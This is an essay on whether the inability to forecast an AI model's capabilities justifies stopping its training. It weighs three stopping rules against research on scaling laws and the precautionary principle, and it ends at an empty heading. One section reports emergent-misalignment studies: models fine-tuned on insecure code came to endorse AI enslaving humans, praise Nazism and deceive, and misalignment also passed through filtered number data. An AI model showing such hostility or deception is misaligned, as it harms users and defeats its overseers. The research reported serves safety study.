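# Unpredictability versus evidence of danger as grounds for stopping AI training

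## Two grounds for stopping a training run

AI developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it. People who work on AI safety and governance disagree about whether this obliges developers to stop training. Some hold that a company must stop training a model if it cannot forecast the model's abilities. Others reply that everyone who makes something new faces this uncertainty, and that only concrete signs of danger, such as an alarming test result or an accident, justify stopping. An intermediate view is that training should stop unless the developer can rule out serious danger. The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable yet built.

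### Training, scaling and what a developer can stop

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units in which every connection has a numerical strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each mistake, over billions or trillions of examples, and the mistakes become rarer. The developer chooses the data, the size of the network and the amount of computation, but doesn't write down what the model should know, and so has to test the trained model to find out what it can do.

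The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training, pre-training and post-training. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad base of knowledge. Post-training refines that base. For mathematics and programming, developers rely heavily on a post-training method called reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises those they don't. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

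Scaling means repeating the training process with more computation and data, and usually a larger network. It has worked well enough that companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres. Bengio and colleagues add that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. So a rule based only on the size of the pre-training run will miss some of what makes models more capable.

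A developer can stop training in several ways, some of which sacrifice much more than others. It can cancel a run and give up the model, losing the money already spent and whatever good the model would have done. It can delay a run that has not started, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did when it put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Or it can pause only reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for two weeks on some of its models, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One reason to single out reinforcement learning is that it can give a capable model access to tools and networks, so the model can do damage before it is released.

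A general moratorium is much larger because it also binds competitors. The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a think tank that works on large-scale risks. It called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute's follow-up, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), explained that power could be measured by the total computation in a training run, and that the pause would not affect other AI research or products already on the market. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project calls for a broader pause, on AI research and development, as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

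Stopping a training run is easy to confuse with finishing it and not releasing the model, or with slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for slowing down, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) specifies that "pacing does not mean halting model training".

### The three principles

The positions are easier to compare as explicit rules.

- The unpredictability ground: if a developer cannot forecast a model's capabilities, that inability is by itself enough reason to stop training the model.
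- The evidence ground: a developer should stop training a model only when there are concrete signs of danger.
- The rule-out ground: a developer should stop training a model unless it can rule out serious danger.

Nobody can predict every output of a model, so defenders of the unpredictability rule must specify which capabilities developers have to forecast and how much error is tolerable. A developer that can't meet this standard must stop, even if it has seen nothing worrying and has no particular harm in mind. But a developer that accurately forecasts that its next model will be able to design a biological weapon has met the standard, so the rule gives it no reason to stop. Anyone who supports the rule will therefore want a second one for foreseeable dangers.

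The evidence ground requires a concrete sign of danger, such as a test in which the model breaks into a computer network or an incident in which it acts without permission. A general argument that powerful systems might turn out badly is not enough, and neither is a missing test result, so the burden of proof stays with whoever wants the halt.

The rule-out ground shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Applying it requires deciding which dangers are serious, how small a remaining chance of them is acceptable, and what kind of demonstration is sufficient. One kind is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under this rule, poor forecasts matter only if they prevent the developer from ruling out a serious danger. For example, a developer would not have to stop training just because it can't predict how well its model will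 translate Finnish.

Under one of the first two rules, unpredictability is enough to justify stopping a training run, while under the other, signs of danger are necessary. The rules can lead to the same decision about a model that has just attacked somebody's servers, but they conflict when training is unpredictable and the developer has seen no signs of danger.

Suppose a company is a third of the way through pre-training a model with ten times as much computation as its last one. Testers take a saved copy and try to get it to break into a practice network, mislead its overseers and help make a pathogen. It does badly at all three, so the tests give no evidence of danger. But the forecasting team badly missed the previous model's final score on eight of twenty tests. For the current model, the team can say only that the finished version will succeed at the network test between 5 and 80 per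 cent of the time.

If unpredictability is the ground for stopping, the company must stop, because the predicted range is too wide to be much of a forecast. If the ground is evidence of danger, it may continue, because every test came back clean. Under the rule-out ground, it should stop for now, because those tests were run on the saved copy, with two thirds of the training still to come. They cannot exclude an 80 per cent success rate at breaking into networks in the finished model, which would be a serious danger.

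Only that last verdict depends on the details. Suppose the team's bad misses all concerned poetry and translation, while its forecasts of dangerous abilities had been close and were now reassuring. The rule-out ground might let the run continue, but the unpredictability ground would still forbid it if its standard covered all capabilities. If the company moved the whole run to machines with no route to the outside world, and could show that the isolation would hold, it might rule out harm during training without forecasting anything, though it would face the same question again before release. The verdict on the evidence ground would not change until there was a bad test result or a serious incident.

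### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

"We don't know what it will do" can describe three different states of knowledge, which we can separate with a small calculation. Suppose finishing a run brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in catastrophe, and let *p* be the chance of catastrophe. Measured by expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, finishing beats stopping when (1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, or equivalently when *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss is 999 times the benefit, the run is worth finishing only when the chance of catastrophe is below one in a thousand.

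Under risk, the possible outcomes have known or well-estimated probabilities, as they usually do for insurers. If good records show that *p* is one in ten thousand, the calculation favours continuing, and anyone who objects has to dispute the values or the method.

Under deep uncertainty, no single set of probabilities can be justified. Competent people might defend any value of *p* from one in a million to one in twenty. That range extends above and below the one-in-a-thousand threshold, so whether the calculation favors stopping or continuing depends on which defensible estimate is used. Averaging the estimates would give a single figure, but the method of averaging would be as hard to justify as any one estimate.

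The most severe form of deep uncertainty is ignorance of some of the possible outcomes. Nobody can propose a probability *p* for an outcome that nobody has thought of. The imagined company is deeply uncertain about whether its model can break into networks, but it knows to test for that. It is ignorant of any ability its testers haven't imagined, so it can't test for it.

Not knowing which dangers to look for is a bigger problem for the evidence and rule-out grounds than for the unpredictability ground. Developers test for dangers that someone has listed, and they can rule out only those they can describe, unless they rely on a general safeguard such as isolation. Much of the unpredictability ground's appeal is that it covers unlisted dangers directly, but it also covers unlisted benefits and trivial effects.

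### Reasons, duties and the power to compel

Other reasons can outweigh a reason to stop a training run, but a duty to stop already takes those reasons into account. Almost everyone in this dispute would grant that unpredictability is a reason for care. The unpredictability ground is the much stronger claim that unpredictability is enough to establish a duty to stop, without any further fact about the model.

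Amodei accepts unpredictability as a reason to stop but denies that it creates a duty to stop. The news site Semafor summarised an earlier Amodei essay as arguing that disaster is plausible because AI is unpredictable. Yet *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Its reasons against a halt include the benefits of AI, the prospect of authoritarian states building it first, and a belief that safe development is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it lost that belief. A defender of the unpredictability ground has to explain why such considerations are irrelevant or always outweighed.

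A state may not be entitled to force a developer to stop a training run, even when the developer ought to stop. A company can hold itself to a strict standard on a hunch, but a state that compels a halt overrides people who disagree, so it needs legal authority, a rule that treats competitors alike and a way to check compliance. An inspector could apply a fixed limit on computation. It would be far harder to enforce a rule that developers must stop when they cannot forecast a model's capabilities well enough, and a company could pass by making forecasts too vague to be proved wrong.

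A single developer might have no duty to stop alone, because its rivals would carry on and the danger would arrive anyway, but a government that could stop all of them might be right to do so. The Future of Life Institute made a similar argument in 2023. It wrote that labs might want a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

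### The letter of March 2023

The open letter is dated 22 March 2023 and had 27,565 signatures by early May. It asked labs for a public and verifiable pause, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one quickly. Its most quoted phrases are about unpredictability. The Future of Life Institute wrote that not even the creators of these systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them, and described the pause as a step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

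The letter sets a different test for continuing. Developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and the confidence must be greater where the possible effects are greater. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". None of this requires anyone to forecast capabilities. The test is a demanding version of the rule-out ground, since it requires good effects as well as the absence of serious danger. The best reading of the letter is that this standard is the actual ground for the pause, and that unpredictability explains why developers could not yet meet it.

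The follow-up answers included some concrete evidence, such as a 2022 demonstration that a model meant for finding medicines could generate biochemical weapons. They also cited the precedent of recombinant DNA, where scientists halted experiments because of potential hazards and a 1975 conference at Asilomar then set rules for resuming the research.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on AI safety theory at OpenAI that year, replied in a blog post, *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*. He thought extreme caution about AI was far from absurd, but asked whether the letter's rationale would also have stopped the printing press, radio, aeroplanes and the internet, whose effects nobody could foresee either. He also asked how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. He said that "one actual major human tragedy" caused by a generative model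 might change his mind. This is close to stopping on evidence of danger, but with a very high bar, because the evidence required is the harm itself. *Why the FLI Open Letter Won't Work*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, objects to this kind of waiting. It argues that because a risk is a harm that has not happened yet, the absence of harm so far is a poor argument against precautions.

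Aaronson considered one opposing position consistent, that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wanted a complete shutdown. On Aaronson's account, people who hold this view would resume scaling only when they understood AI systems deeply enough to explain mathematically why the systems would do nothing bad. This is the strictest form of the rule-out ground. In a comment under Aaronson's post, Alexis Hunt proposed a milder measure, a pause of perhaps eighteen months to prepare regulation for the gaps in knowledge that people can already name. Hunt wrote that it would be incoherent to demand that developers first know all the "unknown unknowns". In the terms used above, Hunt would stop for some kinds of deep uncertainty but not for sheer ignorance.

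Amodei later objected that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then", because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 Amodei considered current models a rich source of such lessons and thought extra time well worth having. All three grounds concern when to stop and leave out whether a developer can learn anything useful during the pause. A developer that stops because it cannot forecast, or cannot rule out a danger, will be no better placed at the end of the pause unless it can learn something in the meantime.

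## What developers can and cannot forecast

The case for stopping AI training because it is unpredictable depends on the premise that developers cannot forecast what a new model will be able to do. Whether this is true depends on what they are forecasting. Developers can predict quite precisely how well a model will guess the next word of a text. They can predict test scores less well, and they have sometimes had no idea how a model would behave.

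### Training loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the token that came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. Researchers measure loss on text held out of the training data. They sometimes report it as perplexity, the exponential of the loss.

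As a developer adds computation, loss falls along a curve that is close to a power law:

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *a* · *C*⁻ᵇ

Here *C* is the amount of computation, *L*₀ is the floor below which more computation cannot reduce the loss, and *a* and *b* are constants the developer estimates from small training runs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) used a version without a floor and put *b* at about 0.05. On that estimate, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent.

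The formula extrapolates a long way. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the company fitted a formula of this kind to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and that it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. But the constants hold only for a particular training method, so a developer that finds a better design or better data has to estimate them again.

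Trends over calendar time are less dependable because they also reflect budgets and discoveries. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, so a forecast that extended the first line would have underestimated the later rate by a factor of about seven.

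In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, replied that public information explains most of the jump. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a lot of unused computing power. gw presented this as the default hypothesis and did not claim to have proved it. If gw is right, OpenAI could have predicted the acceleration, even though it surprised people who were extrapolating from dates.

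Once a run has started, its early results help with forecasting the rest. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 682 public training runs in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. Forecasters saw the first fifth of each run, plus its settings and code, and predicted the remainder. A score of 0 meant the forecast was no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 meant it was perfect. On the smooth loss curves of pre-training and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best scores were 0.43 and 0.13 respectively.

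No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. But showing a forecaster related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39 per cent, so a company with a large private archive of runs may do better than these scores suggest.

### Benchmark scores

Pre-training loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but doesn't account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but o3's capability score was much higher, at 149 compared with 127. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

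In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much downloadable reasoning models improve when perplexity stays the same, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Among models with the same perplexity, the index rose 52 per cent as fast as it did for the best downloadable models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. A perfect forecast of loss would therefore have missed about half of the progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

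Loss can also change suddenly without a matching change in measured capability, as in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster but two broad capability indices showed no break. METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

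Two papers from 2022 shaped the debate about whether developers can predict scores on particular tasks. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, pointed out that loss improves smoothly while specific abilities can appear abruptly. In three-digit addition, for example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues, then collected many such cases and defined an emergent ability as one absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. By this definition, nobody could have predicted an emergent ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

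These papers established that sudden jumps happen, but not how common they are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On some tasks, a model's score *y* follows a simple formula such as *y* = *a* · exp(*cx*) + *b*, where *x* measures the model's error on held-out text. A developer can then fit the constants on small models and predict a large model's score. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, improved this smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Researchers dispute whether sudden jumps are artefacts of the metric, and Lourie and colleagues note that a different scoring rule smooths out some of them but not others.

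Small choices by the researcher also changed the results. Lourie and colleagues found that measuring error on computer code instead of web text sometimes reversed which of two sets of training data appeared better. They also found that, of ten tasks studied by two research groups, three showed different trends in the two studies. In one of these cases, the trend was missing only because the models' losses were too similar for it to show. The 39 per cent therefore describes common practice with openly available research models. It doesn't mean that a leading company's forecasts fail 61 per cent of the time, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques may help.

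*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaced loss with measures derived from expert solutions to tasks. When used to rank a mixed group of reasoning models, these measures had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss. They also forecast accuracy later in training, at up to 18 times as much computation, with about half the error of existing methods. That range is still far shorter than the ten-thousandfold extrapolation of GPT-4's loss.

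*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows simple power laws in controlled experiments, but that post-training can shift the scores of models that used similar amounts of computation. The paper therefore estimates a high boundary that models with a given amount of computation seldom exceed, instead of predicting one score. The boundary may be the more useful forecast for safety, since a developer worried about a dangerous ability mainly wants to know how strong it could get.

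### Dangerous abilities

Most of these studies concern examination-style questions. A model's success at breaking into a computer network is much harder to forecast, because a break-in takes many steps. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model completes each one with the same independent probability *p*. The attack then works with probability *p*²⁰. If a team forecasts that *p* will be between 0.86 and 0.99, its forecast for a single step is quite good, but its forecast for the whole attack runs from 5 to 82 per cent. The company imagined earlier was in almost exactly this position.

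Techniques that people discover after training also make forecasting harder. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models that improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. To forecast a model's capabilities, a developer would have to forecast how people will learn to use it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. They add that experts disagree about how unpredictable jumps in capability are, and that nobody yet knows whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

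One new method looks for early signs of an ability inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined saved copies of small public models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, as they learned to copy a repeated random sequence. Researchers already knew which internal component copying depends on. In all five groups of models, this component strengthened a full saved copy before the ability appeared. This is encouraging, but frontier models are vastly larger. To forecast the ability to break into computer networks in the same way, someone would first have to find out which internal changes precede it.

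Expert judgement has its own limits. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experts gave AI models a 50 per cent chance of solving 55 per cent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI was reporting by November 2026 that one of its models had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Test scores and research results aren't directly comparable, but the experts probably expected slower progress.

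### Behaviour

Developers also need to know how a model will behave, for example whether it will deceive its users. The best-known surprise about behaviour came from a small fine-tuning experiment, first released in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

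But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In some it asserted that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

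In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself.

Before publication, the team also tested whether other researchers expected the result. They mixed the real experiments and outcomes into a long list of possible ones and asked researchers how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, one of the team, said the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans (quoted in Boing Boing, 2025). This is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many would say they had expected it. Evans later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it was only a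 "little survey", but also that no theory he knew of had predicted the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it.

This is a case of ignorance in the strict sense, since hardly anyone had thought of the outcome beforehand. It is weak evidence of how often such things happen, because researchers publish surprising results more readily than expected ones. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes another case. Researchers used a misaligned model to generate sequences of numbers and removed every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

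Now that researchers know about emergent misalignment, they can try to forecast it, with mixed success so far. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where the largest change was a rise of 23 percentage points on a test of deception. Among open models of widely varying sizes, it found that those with better initial alignment tended to deteriorate more. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to minor features of the training data, so forecasts that depend on such details will be fragile. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but differences in the length of the answers explained most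 of the recovery.

### The length of tasks

Some trends have been very regular. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is how long human professionals take to do the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR (2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Bengio and colleagues give a horizon of 30 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, and calculate that the horizon will reach several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if the trend continues.

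*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a similar pattern on a different benchmark, with time horizons growing from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. Because the growth is exponential, small differences in doubling time produce large differences in the forecast. Over two years, a doubling time of 5.8 months multiplies the horizon by about 18, and one of 3.8 months by about 80.

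The measurements are also weakest for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had to estimate the times for the rest. By November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

The trend itself sometimes changes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) reports that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index became roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and each company's line was fairly straight before and after its break. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has estimated that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024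 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. A forecaster who extends the current line will usually be about right for a few months, but can't tell from it when the next break will come.

### Effects in the world

Test results are a poor guide to what happens when people use a model at work. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up, but it slowed them down by 19 per cent on complex tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published about real work inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. One likely reason is that real work is much messier than a benchmark task.

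Forecasters have also erred by underestimating progress. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years to 2024, a threefold acceleration. AI specialists gave a median of 20 per cent, and generalists with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent. METR's estimate that progress has already doubled in speed makes 8 per cent look low.

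Bengio and colleagues consider everything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress plausible by 2030, and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. Whether a model does good or harm will also depend on who uses it and how well others have prepared, so developers cannot determine this in advance by measuring the model.

### Wide forecasts, but not blank ones

According to overfeed.news's report on Pachocki's post, OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. The company can give a narrow range for the loss, but it does not say what the capabilities will be.

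Developers can give a range of outcomes for nearly everything they think to ask about, and some reason to favour one part of that range. The range is narrow for loss when the training method is familiar, and wider for benchmark scores. For a dangerous ability that requires many successful steps, it can cover most of the scale from failure to success. Forecasts of effects in the world can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. The only thing developers cannot forecast at all is behaviour that nobody has imagined, such as emergent misalignment before 2025.

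Unpredictability would almost never be grounds for stopping training if developers only had to forecast loss, but it would have ruled out training every model described here if they had to forecast every kind of behaviour.

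## From "we cannot forecast it" to "we must stop"

Suppose a developer really cannot forecast what its next model will be able to do. Whether it must therefore stop training is a separate question. In its barest form, the argument for stopping has one premise:

1. The developer cannot forecast what the finished model will be able to do.
2. Therefore, the developer must stop training it.

This is invalid, because the premise can be true while the conclusion is false. Someone who crosses two roses can't forecast the colour of the flowers, but has no duty to leave the roses alone. The premise is only about what the developer knows and doesn't mention harm, so no duty follows from it. A valid version needs premises about harm and about the remedy:

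1. The developer cannot forecast what the finished model will be able to do.
2. If the developer cannot forecast this, then for all it knows, the model could cause serious harm.
3. Anyone whose action could, for all they know, cause serious harm must take adequate precautions.
4. Stopping the training is the only adequate precaution.
5. Therefore, the developer must stop training the model.

The conclusion now follows, but each added premise is open to doubt. A forecast with a wide range leaves room for serious harm if the skill is breaking into networks, but not if it is translating Finnish. Almost any action could lead to disaster for all anyone knows, so a duty to take precautions whenever that is true looks far too broad. And a developer can often do something milder than stopping, such as moving the run to isolated machines.

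People have tried to repair the argument in several ways. Hans Jonas's rule and the precautionary principle are meant to justify the duty, and the safeguard and overshoot arguments are meant to show that milder precautions fail. The argument that makers do not control a system that surprises them is meant to show that harm is a real possibility.

### Jonas's rule

Jonas was a German-born American philosopher who wrote about the ethics of technology. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984), he proposed that people should give "greater heed" to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) quotes this rule as an early version of the precautionary principle.

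Unpredictability was central to Jonas's reasoning. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand Guillaume, 2019) explains that Jonas thought the effects of modern technology reach further into the future than anyone can predict. He concluded that people should deliberately imagine the worst outcomes and let fear show them what they have to protect, a method he called the heuristics of fear. He also thought that science would never remove the uncertainty about technology's effects. On Guillaume's reading, a worst case counts if it is possible, and its probability isn't decisive.

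That is very close to the unpredictability ground, but Jonas's rule is for choosing between a bad forecast and a good one, and a developer that cannot forecast anything has neither. Jonas would have the developer imagine a catastrophe instead. But then the imagined catastrophe justifies the halt, and somebody has to explain why it deserves attention when so many others are imaginable.

Turner and Hartzell point out that Jonas doesn't say how much more heed the bad forecast should get. We can put a number on it using the earlier calculation, in which finishing a run brings a benefit *B* or, with probability *p*, a loss *L*. If the loss counts *w* times over, finishing is better than stopping when

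*p* < *B*/(*B* + *wL*)

With a loss 999 times the benefit and *w* = 1, the threshold is one in a thousand. With *w* = 10, it falls to about one in ten thousand. But under deep uncertainty, the defensible estimates of *p* ran from one in a million to one in twenty, a range that includes both thresholds. A moderate extra weight therefore doesn't settle whether to stop. An unlimited weight would, but it would also forbid every action with an imaginable catastrophic result.

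Another objection is that the rule distorts people's beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an argument by Harris and Holm that if we systematically discount reassuring evidence, we will get a false picture of the world and may do more harm than good. Others reply that regulators can reasonably use a different standard of evidence from scientists, because a regulator's aim is to avoid harm rather than to find the truth. This seems to me a good defence of acting early on weak evidence, but not of acting on ignorance alone, since even a lower standard requires some evidence.

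Jonas also anticipated the complaint that prophets of doom are often wrong. The Claremont Review of Books quotes his answer that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". If a halt prevented a catastrophe, people might well conclude afterwards that there had been nothing to fear. So the absence of a catastrophe after a halt would not show whether the halt had been necessary.

### The precautionary principle

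The precautionary principle is a family of principles that allow or require action against a serious threat before scientists have established that the threat is real. According to Turner and Hartzell, the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version. A damage condition specifies the harm. A knowledge condition specifies how much we must know about the causal link between the activity and the harm. A remedy specifies what to do when both conditions hold.

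Two well-known versions are the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference produced in 1992, and the statement from the Wingspread Conference of 1998, where scientists, lawyers and environmentalists met to define the principle. We can set them beside the three grounds for stopping AI training:

| Rule | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | No full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
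| Wingspread statement | Harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautionary measures |
| Unpredictability ground | None specified | Developer cannot forecast the model's capabilities | Stop training |
| Rule-out ground | Serious danger | Developer has not ruled it out | Stop training |
| Evidence ground | Danger | Concrete signs | Stop training, and only then |

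The unpredictability ground has no damage condition. Its knowledge condition is also unusual because it concerns what the model will be able to do, not whether training it will lead to a particular harm. Anyone who wants to derive this ground from the precautionary principle has to add a harm, which makes it much more like the rule-out ground.

The easiest harm to add to the argument is a merely possible catastrophe. The resulting rule forbids anything that might cause one. Manson called it the catastrophe principle and compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because disbelief might bring eternal suffering. A standard reply to Pascal is that God might punish people who believe in order to avoid suffering. Manson similarly objected that any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. For example, halting AI training might let a more reckless developer take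 the lead, so the principle would forbid both continuing and stopping.

A stricter knowledge condition avoids this result, but Turner and Hartzell note that the more evidence of a threat we demand, the less the principle applies to the cases of scientific uncertainty it was supposed to handle. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, applied the principle to AI and found the damage condition clearly satisfied, since many experts think AI could do enormous harm. It doubted that the knowledge condition was satisfied, because experts disagree so strongly.

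Disagreement alone can't rule out applying the principle, or it would never apply to anything controversial. David Resnik's version, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a more useful test: people should take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent, a close analogy or a coherent explanation of how it would happen, even if its probability is unknown. There is a good case that some dangers from AI pass this test, but that case rests on the precedents and explanations, not on the difficulty of forecasting the next model.

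The precautionary principle also leaves open which precaution to take. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and preparing to repair it. Stopping a training run is abstention, which is usually the most expensive of the four. Resnik requires reasonable measures to be proportionate and cost-effective, and under the Wingspread statement people must examine all the alternatives. So even when the principle applies to a training run, showing that the developer must stop requires a further argument.

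The verdict also depends on how many decisions we assess together. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that each new AI system may add only a tiny chance of extinction and bring large benefits, while the whole series of systems adds a substantial chance. Suppose each of 100 training runs independently has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. A precautionary rule that applied above 1 per cent would permit every run but forbid the series. Vredenburgh finds no basis in the principle for choosing which scope to use, and doubts that politicians will take the longer view. This makes the principle a better basis for an industry-wide policy than for a duty to cancel a particular run.

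The duty to take precautions might instead rest on the rights of the people exposed. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks by others, though other considerations can override it. An absolute right would make society impossible, since nobody could drive a car. He suggests that imposing a risk is acceptable when it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. By this standard, a developer would have to justify the danger to the people who bear it, and a large total benefit would not be enough. The developer would owe them this justification even if it could forecast the danger perfectly, so unpredictability has no special role in the argument.

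### Which possibilities to take seriously

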